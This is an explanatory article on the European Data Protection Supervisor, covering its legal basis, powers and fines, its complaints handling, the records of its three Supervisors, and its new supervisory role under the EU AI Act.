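# The European Data Protection Supervisor: history, mandate and successive Supervisors

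## What is the European Data Protection Supervisor, and what can it do?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the independent authority that checks how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data (any information relating to an identified or identifiable person). The authority is based in Brussels, and the person who heads it has the same title. The EDPS also advises on EU legislation that affects personal data and works with national data protection authorities. Since 2024 it has also had a role under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Three people have served as Supervisor since 2004: Peter Hustinx, Giovanni Buttarelli and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who was still in office in December 2026, two years after his five-year term ended.

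The EDPS supervises roughly 70 EU bodies, from the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs the administration, to specialised agencies such as Europol, the police agency. These bodies hold staff files, medical records, job applications, and data on crime suspects and visa applicants. National regulators, such as those in France and Poland, enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against companies and public bodies in their own countries. The GDPR does not cover processing by the EU institutions, so without the EDPS no privacy authority would supervise those institutions.

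### The legal basis

The member states set out to close that gap in the Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997. It made European data protection law binding on the institutions from 1 January 1999 and required an independent supervisory body before that date. But the treaty only came into force in May 1999, so the deadline passed before it was binding. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, then passed Regulation 45/2001, which gave people enforceable rights against the institutions and created the EDPS. The office started on 17 January 2004, five years after the treaty's deadline.

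The Lisbon Treaty strengthened the legal basis for this arrangement in December 2009. The right to data protection is now set out in Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), the resolution signing off the office's accounts for that year, notes that Article 16 also requires an independent authority to control compliance with data protection rules. Parliament and the Council can therefore change the office's powers through ordinary legislation, but they could not abolish independent control unless the member states changed the treaties.

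The present legal basis is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018), which replaced the 2001 law. Its main purpose was to align the institutions' rules with the GDPR, and courts should interpret the two alike where they follow the same principles. The regulation introduced fines and added a separate chapter on "operational" data, such as the data EU bodies use in criminal investigations, although that chapter did not at first apply to Europol or the European Public Prosecutor's Office. It also provides for a single Supervisor with a secretariat, and abolished the post of Assistant Supervisor, the deputy under the old law.

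The same text guarantees the Supervisor's independence in several ways. The Supervisor may not seek or take instructions from anybody, may not hold any other job, and is paid the same as a judge of the Court of Justice. The staff answer only to the Supervisor, and the office has its own heading in the EU budget.

### Three tasks

Supervision is the EDPS's oldest task and the one most like the work of a national regulator. In March 2025, for example, it ruled on an EU institution that had been regularly sending its employees' contact details, employment information and nationality to the Permanent Representations, the member states' embassies to the EU. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the rules on EU privileges and immunities allowed the institution to share only names, grades and addresses. The EDPS reprimanded the institution, ordered it to stop sending the other data,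 and issued guidance to all the other institutions.

The EDPS's second task is to advise on legislation. The Commission must consult it after adopting a legislative proposal that affects people's rights over their data. The Commission must also consult it on international agreements and when preparing the detailed rules that implement a law. The EDPS normally has up to eight weeks to reply. It answered 145 such requests in 2025, up from 97 in 2024. The 2025 total covers everything from full opinions to informal comments.

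The advice is not binding. In February 2026, for instance, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities and the EDPS, adopted a joint opinion on the Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the National Law Review, they largely endorsed the package but were uneasy about its narrower approach to defining personal data. The legislators could decide whether to act on that concern.

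The third task is to cooperate with national authorities, because many EU databases have a central part and a national part, and no single regulator can supervise both. The EDPS and its national counterparts divide the supervision and meet at least twice a year to coordinate it. They added the Entry/Exit System, the register of non-EU travellers crossing the EU's external borders, to the systems they supervise jointly when it began operating on 12 October 2025.

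The EDPS is also a member of the EDPB and supplies its secretariat. The EDPS employs the secretariat's staff and pays them from its budget, but they take instructions on Board business from the Board's chair.

### Powers and fines

To find out what is going on, the EDPS can demand any information or personal data it needs from an institution, and it can enter the institution's premises and examine the equipment there. If it finds a problem, Regulation 2018/1725 offers the following measures, in rough order of severity:

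- A warning that planned processing is likely to break the rules.
- A reprimand for processing that has already broken them. One institution received a reprimand in December 2025 for disclosing email addresses in response to a request for public access to documents.
- An order, for example to answer a person's request, to erase data, to tell people about a data breach, or to bring processing into line by a set date.
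- A temporary or permanent ban on processing.
- Suspension of data flows to a particular recipient. In March 2024 the EDPS ordered the Commission to suspend flows to Microsoft and its affiliates outside the European Economic Area by 9 December of that year.
- A fine.
- Referral to the Court of Justice.

The EDPS's power to bring cases before the EU courts has proved contentious. In 2022 it asked them to annul two provisions that Parliament and the Council had added to Europol's founding law. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, rejected the action in September 2023, and the EDPS appealed to defend its right to bring such a case.

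The EDPS can fine an institution only if it has failed to comply with an order, and the fines are small. The European Parliament and Council capped them at €25,000 per infringement and €250,000 per year for breaches of organisational duties, such as those on security and record-keeping. For breaches of the basic principles, of people's rights or of the rules on transfers abroad, the caps are €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 per year. The GDPR's ceilings for companies are at least 400 times as high per infringement. National regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover for the less serious group of infringements, and €20 million or 4% for the more serious, whichever is higher in each case.

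The comparison with companies is a little unfair to the EU legislators, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether its own public bodies can be fined at all. But the sums are hard to take seriously as a deterrent. The Council of the European Union's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026) puts the Commission's administrative spending at about €4.68 billion, so the maximum annual fine of €500,000 would be roughly one ten-thousandth of it. The money would then go into the general EU budget, which also funds the Commission. An order to stop processing data or cut off a supplier can disrupt an institution's work more than the maximum fine would.

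The EDPS has no authority over the Court of Justice's judicial work, so it can look into how the Court handles its employees' files but not how judges use personal data in deciding a case. Its powers also vary among the bodies that handle the most sensitive data. The founding laws of Europol, Eurojust (the agency for cooperation between prosecutors) and the European Public Prosecutor's Office each define the EDPS's powers differently. The law on Frontex, the border agency, does not regulate EDPS supervision of operational data, according to the European Commission (2026), which has proposed bringing all four bodies' rules closer to the standard list of powers.

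### The route of a complaint

In broad terms, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected people's comments and passed them to a consultancy without telling them. The resulting dispute reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

She can raise the matter with the agency's data protection officer, who monitors its compliance from the inside, as one does in each institution, or go directly to the EDPS. Complaining is free, and a non-profit organisation can do it on her behalf. Most admissible complaints come from the institutions' own staff, who do not need to go through their superiors. The Commission is the most frequent target.

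The EDPS first checks whether a complaint falls within its mandate, and most do not. In 2025 it received 133 admissible complaints and 2,725 inadmissible ones, typically about private companies or national authorities. The office still has to read and answer every inadmissible complaint. There were 555 of these in 2024, and the EDPS's *2025 Annual Activity Report* attributes the increase partly to AI-based tools that send people to the wrong regulator.

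If the complaint is admissible, the EDPS hears both sides and may inspect the agency. It can also refer the matter back to the data protection officer or broker a settlement, so some cases end without a formal decision. Since July 2024, the agency has been able to comment on a "preliminary assessment", similar to a draft decision, before the EDPS rules against it. If the EDPS doesn't inform the complainant of progress or an outcome within three months, its silence legally counts as a refusal, which the complainant can challenge in court.

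That safeguard matters because the office is slow to handle complaints. In November 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions, found maladministration in a case where the EDPS had taken six years to assess a complaint and had failed to keep the complainant informed. The European Parliament raised the case in its 2026 resolution and urged the EDPS to set targets for handling complaints. The office had 180 admissible complaints open at the end of 2025 and had concluded 79 during the year, a rate at which the backlog would take more than two years to clear.

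The complainant or the agency can challenge an EDPS decision in the EU courts. The complainant can also claim compensation from the agency for any damage. In the SRB case, the agency sued after the EDPS found that it should have told commenters who would receive their comments. The SRB had replaced the names with codes before sending the comments on, and it won in the General Court. The EDPS appealed, and on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside.

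The Court held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. But an institution's duty to inform people arises when it collects their data, so whether the consultancy could later identify them did not affect the SRB's duty. The case went back to the General Court, which closed it in December 2025 after the SRB dropped it. Meanwhile, the Commission had used the point about recipients as the basis for the narrower definition in the Digital Omnibus that worried the EDPS and the EDPB.

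### Data protection officers

The EDPS is too small to monitor 70 institutions from outside, so it relies a good deal on the data protection officers inside them. Every institution must have one, although small institutions can share. The officer advises management and staff, monitors compliance, can investigate on their own initiative, and reports directly to the top of the organisation. According to the EDPS (2026), the role dates from 2002, so in practice it is older than the Supervisor's.

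The data protection officer is normally an employee of the institution he or she checks, which is an obvious weakness. Regulation 2018/1725 therefore forbids the institution to give the officer instructions and sets a renewable term of three to five years. The institution can dismiss the officer early only if he or she no longer meets the conditions for the job and the EDPS consents.

Two institutions broke that last rule in cases that the EDPS decided in 2025: the Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, and the European Defence Agency. The agency's chief executive had written to ask for consent, and the EDPS (2025) opened a procedure to examine the facts and check whether the legal conditions were met. It still concluded that the agency had breached the requirement. The EDPS only reprimanded the two institutions, partly because they had acknowledged responsibility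 and taken corrective action.

The EDPS then issued general guidance on the officers' role in December 2025. On 16 January 2026 it adopted Decision 01/2026, which sets binding rules on how all EU institutions must obtain its consent to dismiss an officer before the end of the term. The 2018 law already gave the EDPS this veto, although PPC Land's *EU watchdog tightens grip on data privacy officers with dismissal veto power* (2026) presented the decision as a tightening of the office's grip. The decision adds a fixed procedure, which makes it harder for an institution to claim that it did not know what to ask for or when.

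### Budget and staff

The EDPS had a budget of €26.97 million in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Almost a third of that, €8.68 million, paid for the EDPB, so the Supervisor's own work cost about €18.3 million. For 2026 the office asked for 27% more money and 26 extra posts, mostly to handle new duties such as those under the AI Act. It got a 13.7% increase, which would bring the total to around €30.7 million. It also got 12 posts for officials (five of them for the EDPB) and five for contract staff.

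The EDPS had 137 staff at the end of 2024, up from 129 in 2023, according to the European Parliament. The breakdown by nationality in the EDPS's activity report adds up to 144 a year later, including those who work for the EDPB.

These numbers affect which cases the office pursues. In February 2025 it closed its investigations into data transfers under the institutions' cloud contracts with Microsoft and Amazon, partly because a related case was before the courts and partly, the EDPS said, because it lacked resources. The office is unlikely to get many more resources in 2027. The Commission trimmed every institution's administrative budget in its draft for that year, and in September 2026 the Council of the European Union welcomed the result as consistent with its own wish to keep staffing stable.

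## What did Peter Hustinx and Giovanni Buttarelli make of the office between 2004 and 2019?

The office was short of people and money from its first day. Peter Hustinx, the first Supervisor, and his deputy, Joaquín Bayo Delgado, started work on 2 February 2004 in a borrowed room at the European Parliament. In the EDPS's *Two decades of personal data protection. What next?* (2024), a book of essays for the office's twentieth anniversary, Hustinx recalls that Parliament found them an empty floor nearby and two staff on loan on the third day. A week later they learned that nobody had approved their draft budget. Hielke Hijmans, one of the first recruits, remembers other EU lawyers asking whether he couldn't have found something else to do.

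Hustinx had spent most of his career on data protection. According to *Peter Hustinx*, a profile by the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, he helped to draft Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. He ran the Dutch data protection authority from 1991 to 2004. For four of those years he also chaired the Article 29 Working Party, the forum of national regulators that preceded the EDPB. Leonardo Cervera Navas, the EDPS's secretary general, who worked with all three Supervisors, describes him as careful and mostly legalistic, with dozens of folders around his office. Hustinx's motto was "be selective to be effective".

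### Prior checking

Hustinx's main tool for supervising the institutions was "prior checking". Under Regulation 45/2001, a data protection officer had to notify the EDPS of any processing likely to present specific risks, such as the handling of health data or the appraisal of staff. The EDPS studied the documents, issued an opinion with recommendations by a set deadline, and then checked what the institution had done in response.

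The law assumed that these checks would come before processing began. Most of the systems were already running when the office opened, but Hustinx checked them anyway. He concedes that this went largely beyond the letter of the law but considers it extremely effective. The office issued about 900 such opinions in ten years and turned what it learned into general guidelines.

Prior checking suited a small authority, because the institutions had to bring their riskiest files to it. The office continued to receive few complaints. Hustinx suggests this could count as a success, although it may also be that few people knew where to complain. He was gentler in enforcement. He did not publish a policy on using the office's powers until December 2010, and many of its inspections ended with an agreement to comply more fully by a certain date. Regulation 2018/1725 later dropped routine prior checking.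 Institutions now assess the risks themselves and consult the EDPS in advance only if a high risk remains.

### A voice in legislation and in court

The 2001 regulation also required the Commission to consult the EDPS on proposals "relating to" people's rights in data processing. In a policy paper of March 2005, Hustinx took this to mean any legislation with an impact on data protection, though the Commission could have read it as covering only data protection laws. He went on to issue opinions even on road transport. He also offered informal, unpublished comments on drafts before the Commission had publicly committed itself, and asked to see proposals on police and criminal justice, which were then outside the ordinary Community system.

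The Commission accepted this, and its secretary general issued internal instructions to that effect. From 2007 Hustinx drew up a yearly list of expected proposals, marking in red those on which he would issue an opinion and in yellow those on which he might. He issued about 170 formal opinions in ten years. Cervera Navas thinks persuading the Commission to consult so widely was perhaps Hustinx's best contribution, and the 2018 regulation adopted his broad reading.

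Hustinx won the right to intervene in a case about passenger name records, the details that travellers give when they book a flight. In 2004 the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul two decisions that allowed the sharing of these records with the US authorities, and Hustinx applied to support Parliament. The Court's Statute opened such cases to member states, the main EU institutions and parties that could show an interest, so it was doubtful whether the EDPS qualified. In March 2005 the Court allowed the EDPS to intervene, reasoning that the regulation giving it this power implemented a treaty article and so could depart from the Statute.

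The EDPS's arguments made no difference to the result. The Court annulled both decisions in May 2006 because they had the wrong legal basis. But the office could now take part in other cases, including one the Commission brought over the independence of Germany's data protection authorities. In its 2010 judgment in that case, the Court relied partly on the guarantee of independence in the EDPS's founding regulation.

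That year the Court of Justice also rejected, on appeal, Hustinx's approach to reconciling data protection with public access to the institutions' documents. He had set it out in a 2005 paper, and the lower EU court had followed it in *Bavarian Lager*, a case about a beer importer who wanted the names of people at a Commission meeting. The EDPS then had to issue a second paper explaining which parts of the first no longer held.

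### Privacy by design

The EDPS turned to technology in March 2010 with its opinion *Promoting Trust in the Information Society by Fostering Data Protection and Privacy* (2010). In it, Hustinx argued for "privacy by design", which means building safeguards into a system from its initial design to its disposal. Ann Cavoukian, the privacy commissioner of Ontario, had already promoted the idea, and the Article 29 Working Party had asked for a binding rule in December 2009.

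He argued that legislation was needed because people will not trust new technologies unless their data are safe, and because by the time a system is in use it is often too expensive to fix and too late to undo the harm. The market was not solving the problem. The Commission had called on businesses in 2007 to develop privacy-enhancing technologies, but neither manufacturers nor the organisations using their products had done so consistently. Users seldom asked for them, partly because many assumed they were already protected.

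Existing law did not fill the gap either, because the 1995 Data Protection Directive placed its duties mainly on "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process data, and not on the people who design and make the technology. A regulator could punish a company for ignoring someone's request to see their data, but it was much less clear that the regulator could demand a system designed to answer such requests quickly and automatically.

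Hustinx therefore wanted a general duty that would bind designers and manufacturers as well as controllers, without prescribing any particular technology. He also wanted specific measures for social networks, web browsers and RFID tags, the radio chips that shops attach to goods. If self-regulation failed, he said, the law should require shops to deactivate the tags at the till unless the customer chose otherwise.

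He got about half of this. The GDPR and Regulation 2018/1725 made data protection by design a legal obligation and added "data protection by default". But Article 25 of the GDPR, as Mondaq summarises it, puts the duty on the controller. The preamble only encourages manufacturers to take it into account. So if a hospital buys a badly designed records system, the hospital is responsible for it under the GDPR, but the company that sold it may not be.

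Hustinx gave the EDPS its own technology unit in 2012. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, the office began talking to internet engineers who shared its concern. It helped found the Internet Privacy Engineering Network, which first met in Berlin in September 2014.

### Big data and market power

By then Hustinx had turned to the economics of data. In June 2013 he asked a seminar of competition lawyers whether a dominant company that broke data protection law might also be abusing its market position. He admitted that he did not yet have an answer. He also asked how valid people's consent is when they have hardly any alternative to a dominant provider.

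In the EDPS's *Privacy and competitiveness in the age of big data* (2014), Hustinx argued that the biggest online companies gain power by controlling the personal information that users provide in exchange for "free" services. Regulators could overlook this because they were used to markets in which people pay money. He thought that because competition, consumer and data protection authorities rarely worked together, competition rules were less effective and companies had less reason to offer more private services. He proposed guidance on "free" services, cooperation on investigations and a review of competition law for digital markets.

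He called the opinion "preliminary" and meant it to start a debate. The first debate was a closed workshop that the EDPS held in June 2014. *Interplay between data protection, competition law & consumer rights* (2014), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes that the workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which bars participants from attributing what they hear. Christian D'Cunha and Anna Colaps, two insiders, recall in the EDPS's anniversary book that competition specialists were generally polite but dismissive.

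A test case came almost at once, when Facebook offered $19 billion for WhatsApp, a company with about half a billion users and around $10 million in revenue that year. Revenue alone does little to explain the purchase. Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic approved it and largely set aside the data protection concerns. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it incorrect or misleading information during the review. Facebook had claimed that it could not automatically match the users of the two services.

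The law has since moved much closer to Hustinx's position. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent should not count where there is a "clear imbalance" between a person and the organisation using their data, although an article would have been stronger. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, and answered the question Hustinx had left open. It held that a competition authority may consider a GDPR breach when deciding whether a company has abused its dominance, provided it cooperates with the data protection regulators.

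The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest platforms, also forbids them to combine people's data across their services without consent. D'Cunha and Colaps credit the EDPS's work with spurring the EU towards such laws. Their claim is hard to weigh, since both worked for the office and many others were worried about the same companies by then.

### Buttarelli and the limits of the law

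Giovanni Buttarelli, an Italian judge and former secretary general of Italy's data protection authority, had been Hustinx's deputy since January 2009. The two had often clashed in the Article 29 Working Party, and Cervera Navas calls Buttarelli's arrival in Brussels "a bit stormy". When Buttarelli became Supervisor in December 2014, with Wojciech Wiewiórowski as his deputy, he set out to do things differently. He courted the press, left work to the last minute and became so popular at international conferences that someone called him "the George Clooney of data protection".

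Buttarelli's strategy for his five-year term (EDPS, 2015) was for the EU to "lead by example" in a global debate about privacy. His first big task was the GDPR, which was in its final negotiations. He took part personally, urging legislators to adopt simpler rules that would last a generation. He kept in his office a newspaper that called him "Mr. GDPR". Cervera Navas regards his work on the GDPR and on setting up the EDPB as his major contribution, but notes that others also helped create the GDPR.

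Before legislators had finished the GDPR, Buttarelli argued that it would not be sufficient. "In today's digital environment, adherence to the law is not enough," he wrote in the EDPS's *Towards a new digital ethics* (Opinion 4/2015). As the cost of collecting and storing data fell, he reasoned, few practical limits remained on what organisations could gather. Data protection law relies partly on consent, but people increasingly had to disclose information to take part in ordinary life, and few could refuse. Companies then combined the traces into profiles and used them for important decisions, often without the person's knowledge. To show that such profiles could be wrong, Buttarelli cited a US study of 1,000 consumers' credit reports in which 26% had material errors.

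He thought such practices threatened human dignity, which the Charter of Fundamental Rights declares inviolable, because they could reduce a person to a tool for somebody else's purposes. He therefore rejected the popular remedy of treating people as owners of their data who could sell it at a fair price. He argued that personal data is bound up with the person and that EU law does not let anyone waive the right to data protection.

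He instead proposed an "ecosystem" in which regulators, the organisations using data, engineers and individuals would each take some responsibility. The existing legal principles would stay, but someone had to ask whether a new technology needed the identifiable data of billions of people to deliver its benefits, much as ethics committees already examine research on genetic data.

The opinion has no clear test for identifying processing that is lawful but unethical. Buttarelli left that to an Ethics Advisory Group of outside experts, which he presented in January 2016. Its task, as quoted in DataEthics' *Ethics for the Digital Age*, was to "reconsider the ethical dimension" of the relationships between rights, technology, markets and business models. The group's 2018 report described problems but contained no draft rules. It warned of a "scored society", in which organisations sort people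 by what algorithms predict about them, and of a trade in data that shifts value from people to the information about them.

Some scholars saw more legal potential in the idea. *Some reflections on dignity as an alternative legal concept* builds on Opinion 4/2015 and explores whether dignity could constrain big data.

### The Digital Clearinghouse

Buttarelli also tried to put Hustinx's work on market power to practical use. Bristows' *The privacy/ competition law overlap* (2016) reports that in September 2016 he recommended that merger control should take personal data into account and that regulators should form a voluntary network. The network became the Digital Clearinghouse, where privacy, competition and consumer authorities could compare cases in which their responsibilities overlapped. Media and financial regulators joined later.

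D'Cunha and Colaps recall that the first meetings, in Brussels, were difficult. Each authority was used to handling its own cases, and it was not obvious why it should discuss them with others or perhaps hand them over. The Clearinghouse could not oblige any authority to do either. According to the law firm Wiggin, Buttarelli counted it a success that he had brought the regulators together at all. That is fair, but the result was modest for an initiative meant to change how they enforced the law. The project later moved to two universities and a think tank.

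The Digital Markets Act has since created a more official version, a high-level group of European regulators, including the EDPS, that advises the Commission on applying that law. The act also requires the largest platforms to tell the Commission about planned purchases of other digital businesses, however small. This only partly meets Buttarelli's proposal on mergers, because it does not by itself give the Commission a new ground for blocking one.

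### The 2018 conference and the argument about ethics

Under Buttarelli, the EDPS and the Bulgarian data protection authority hosted the fortieth annual conference of the world's privacy regulators in Brussels in October 2018. He devoted its public part to digital ethics. The guests included Tim Cook of Apple, according to the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *EDPS welcomes delegates to Brussels for 40th International Conference* (2018).

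In their closed session, the regulators adopted a Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence, which the EDPS had drafted with the French and Italian authorities. They asked that AI systems be fair and intelligible, that those responsible for them remain accountable and watch for harmful effects, and that designers build in privacy from the start. They also wanted developers to reduce unlawful bias and people to have more control over how AI systems affect them. In the declaration, they called for common international principles for governing AI and set up a permanent working group to pursue them.

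None of this was binding, but the AI Act of 2024 made parts of it law for "high-risk" systems. Their developers must examine training data for bias and explain how the systems work to the organisations that use them. Others besides the regulators in Brussels had also asked for such rules.

Promoting ethics is awkward for a regulator. People can complain about a breach of the law, and an authority can order the offender to stop, but nobody can enforce an ethical principle in that way. A company might well prefer appointing an ethics board to collecting less data, and it could start to treat its legal duties as one more set of values to weigh up. This objection applied especially to Buttarelli because most of Opinion 4/2015 concerned private companies, over which the EDPS had no power. The GDPR, with its large fines, had only begun to apply in May 2018, and national regulators still had to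 show that they could enforce it.

Buttarelli replied that ethics should support the law and add to it. In *An ethical approach to fundamental rights*, an article on the conference's website, he argued that ethics could at least keep the GDPR's practical effects robust, and that society should supplement data protection principles where necessary. In *Choose Humanity*, his speech to the conference, Buttarelli (2018) said that ethics comes before, during and after the law, informing how people draft and interpret laws and giving them reasons to change bad ones. His argument is persuasive for areas such as AI, where the EU had no dedicated law in 2018, but less so for companies that were already breaking the rules, because stopping them required a regulator with the staff and the will to do it.

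The office's less publicised technical work did more for its day-to-day supervision. In 2018 it decided to inspect the websites of EU institutions remotely but found no suitable software, so it wrote its own. The Website Evidence Collector automatically records evidence of how a site handles visitors' data. The EDPS released the code in July 2019 for other regulators and website owners to use. Buttarelli, who had been ill since before the Brussels conference, died in August, and Wiewiórowski took over.

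## How did the office come to supervise AI under Wojciech Wiewiórowski?

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, a Polish lawyer, headed Poland's data protection authority from 2010 to 2014 and then served as Buttarelli's deputy. He became Supervisor in December 2019 and has stayed on since his term expired because nobody has replaced him. He has been more willing than Hustinx was to give orders to powerful institutions, with mixed results. He has also had to build an AI authority within the EDPS, which now calls itself the EU's "data protection and AI authority".

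### Europol's data

National police forces send Europol data in bulk, such as the contents of seized phones. Europol's founding law allowed it to process data only on certain categories of people, including suspects, witnesses and victims. The EDPS found that Europol was keeping large datasets without establishing whether the people in them belonged to any of these categories, so it held data on people with no established link to crime. On 3 January 2022 Wiewiórowski ordered Europol to sort each new dataset within six months and erase whatever it had not sorted by then. He gave it a year to do the same with the data it already held.

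Legislators superseded the order within six months. Agence Europe reported that member states considered the data crucial to their investigations. In June 2022 an amended Europol law came into force with two transitional provisions, Articles 74a and 74b. These let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already shared with it, according to Wahl (2023) in *General Court*.

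In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU courts to annul these articles, arguing that Parliament and the Council had undermined its independence by making an earlier decision ineffective. The General Court refused to hear the case because the articles did not directly affect the EDPS's legal situation, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023). In May 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, sided with the EDPS, but the Court dismissed the appeal on 17 November 2026.

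Under the Court's reasoning, Parliament or the Commission can challenge any EU law, but the EDPS, much like a private company, must show that the law directly concerns its own legal position. The EDPS could not do so because the amendment had not formally taken away any of its powers. The judges also pointed out that the EDPS is not a "constitutional" body, according to Baldari's *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (2026).

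Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* ("EU ruling makes the EU's data protection authority meaningless"), objects that the EDPS had complained of losing the effect of an order, not of losing a power. He writes for a Swedish campaign group, and his title is overstated, since the EDPS can still investigate Europol and give it orders, but his objection is a good one. The Court did not decide whether the two articles are lawful, and two of the institutions best placed to challenge them wrote them. A person whose data Europol holds could in principle still raise the question in court.

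Europol has remained a concern for the EDPS. In July 2026 the campaign group Front-Lex asked the EDPS to ban Europol's "unlawful" processing, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). Oren's *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (2026) reported that by early November the EDPS had opened a new investigation into the agency's handling of sensitive data. A new proposal would give Europol "unprecedented access" to data on cross-border investigations, according to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026).

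### Microsoft 365 and the Single Resolution Board

The EDPS had more success against the Commission over its use of Microsoft 365 for office work. On 8 March 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough what data Microsoft could collect and why, and that data leaving the European Economic Area lacked proper safeguards. It ordered the Commission to suspend those transfers and bring its use of the software into line with the law by 9 December. The Commission and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary sued.

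While the court actions were pending, the Commission defined the purposes of the processing more clearly, tightened its control over transfers and strengthened the safeguards on disclosure. The EDPS closed its case in July 2025 after concluding that these changes had remedied the infringements. The Commission and Microsoft dropped their actions on 28 July.

In its annual report for 2025, the EDPS treats the withdrawal as confirming the relevance of its findings. That goes a little far, since no judge ruled on them. The practical result was still useful, because the Commission kept its software on better terms and other institutions can now use the same contract.

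The SRB case had smaller stakes but raised the more general legal question of whether coded data are still personal data. The consultancy Deloitte had received the comments, which came from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank that the SRB had wound up. The EDPS ruled against the SRB in 2020, and although it only recommended better privacy notices in future, the SRB sued.

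In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that whether coded data counts as personal data can depend on who receives it, but it upheld the EDPS's position on the duty to inform people. It also confirmed that a person's opinions are inherently linked to that person. An institution that sends coded staff records to an AI supplier would have the same duty to inform its staff, even if the supplier could not identify them.

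### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft named the EDPS as the authority for AI in the EU institutions. The EDPS was the obvious candidate because it already supervised those institutions. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) told members of the European Parliament that many early commentators also took the choice as a hint that member states should give the role to their own data protection authorities. Several did, but others chose differently, mainly because they had a much wider market to supervise.

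In June 2021 the EDPS and the EDPB adopted a joint opinion on the draft AI Act. They welcomed the EDPS's new role but wanted the legislators to spell out what it involved. Buttarelli had promoted unenforceable ethical principles for AI, but the joint opinion asked for bans. The two bodies wanted to prohibit anyone from using AI to automatically recognise people in public spaces, whether by face, gait, voice or any other feature. They also wanted to ban AI that uses biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation, and almost all AI that infers emotions.

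The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, gave them part of this. It forbids the police to identify people remotely in public in real time, with exceptions such as finding missing persons or suspects in serious crimes. It allows identification from recorded footage under stricter rules. Its ban on inferring emotions applies only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

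In June 2024, before the new law took effect, the EDPS published guidance on how institutions could use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, without breaking Regulation 2018/1725. The guidance covered questions such as when an institution has a legal basis for using personal data and what to do about inaccurate output. The EDPS revised it in 2025, adding a compliance checklist and clearer advice on dividing responsibility between an institution and its suppliers.

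The office has also used its ordinary data protection powers on AI projects. It audited HUMAINT, a project on human behaviour and machine intelligence at the Commission's research centre, and found shortcomings in the project's data retention periods, its security and the lawfulness of its processing of sensitive data.

### Powers under the AI Act

The AI Act treats AI systems as products, so the EDPS now works more like an inspector of machinery or toys. Article 70(9) makes it the competent authority for the EU institutions, and Article 74(9) makes it their market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems in use. It can demand documents, make unannounced inspections, order corrections, restrict the use of a system or order its withdrawal. As with data protection, it has no authority over the Court of Justice's judicial work. *AI ACT PREPAREDNESS AT EDPS & EUIs* (Parisini, 2025) notes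 that each member state needs at least two authorities for the tasks that the EDPS handles alone.

Article 43(1) also makes the EDPS a "notified body", which tests and certifies a system before anyone uses it. The EDPS has this role only for high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Even for these, an institution can sometimes rely on its own internal checks. Frontex, for example, might need a certificate from the EDPS for a new face recognition system but not for software that sorts its invoices.

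Under Article 100 of the AI Act, the EDPS can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other infringements. These limits are 30 and 15 times the maximum it can impose for a single data protection infringement, and it can fine an institution that has not disobeyed an order. As with data protection fines, the money goes back into the EU budget. Companies face much higher fines under Article 99, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and €15 million or 3% for most other infringements.

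Anyone, including a company or organisation, can complain to the EDPS if they have grounds to think that an institution's AI system breaks the Act. Complaints under data protection law normally have to come from the person whose data is at issue or someone acting for them.

### Which duties apply now

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the EDPS had planned its preparations around that date. An amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules and gave most institutions another 16 months. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

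| Date | What applies to the EU institutions |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | The EDPS's power to fine under Article 100 |
| 2 August 2026 | Market surveillance, complaints, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; the end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content |
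| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, policing and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery |

SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* lists the four later changes to the timetable, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives 2 December 2026 as the date for the new bans. The 2024 Act gave the EU's large border and police databases, such as the Visa Information System, even longer to comply. They have until the end of 2030 if their AI components are in service before August 2027.

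In December 2026 the EDPS can punish an institution for using a banned AI system, but it cannot yet enforce the detailed rules for high-risk systems, which its supervision is mainly meant to cover.

### An AI recruitment tool, step by step

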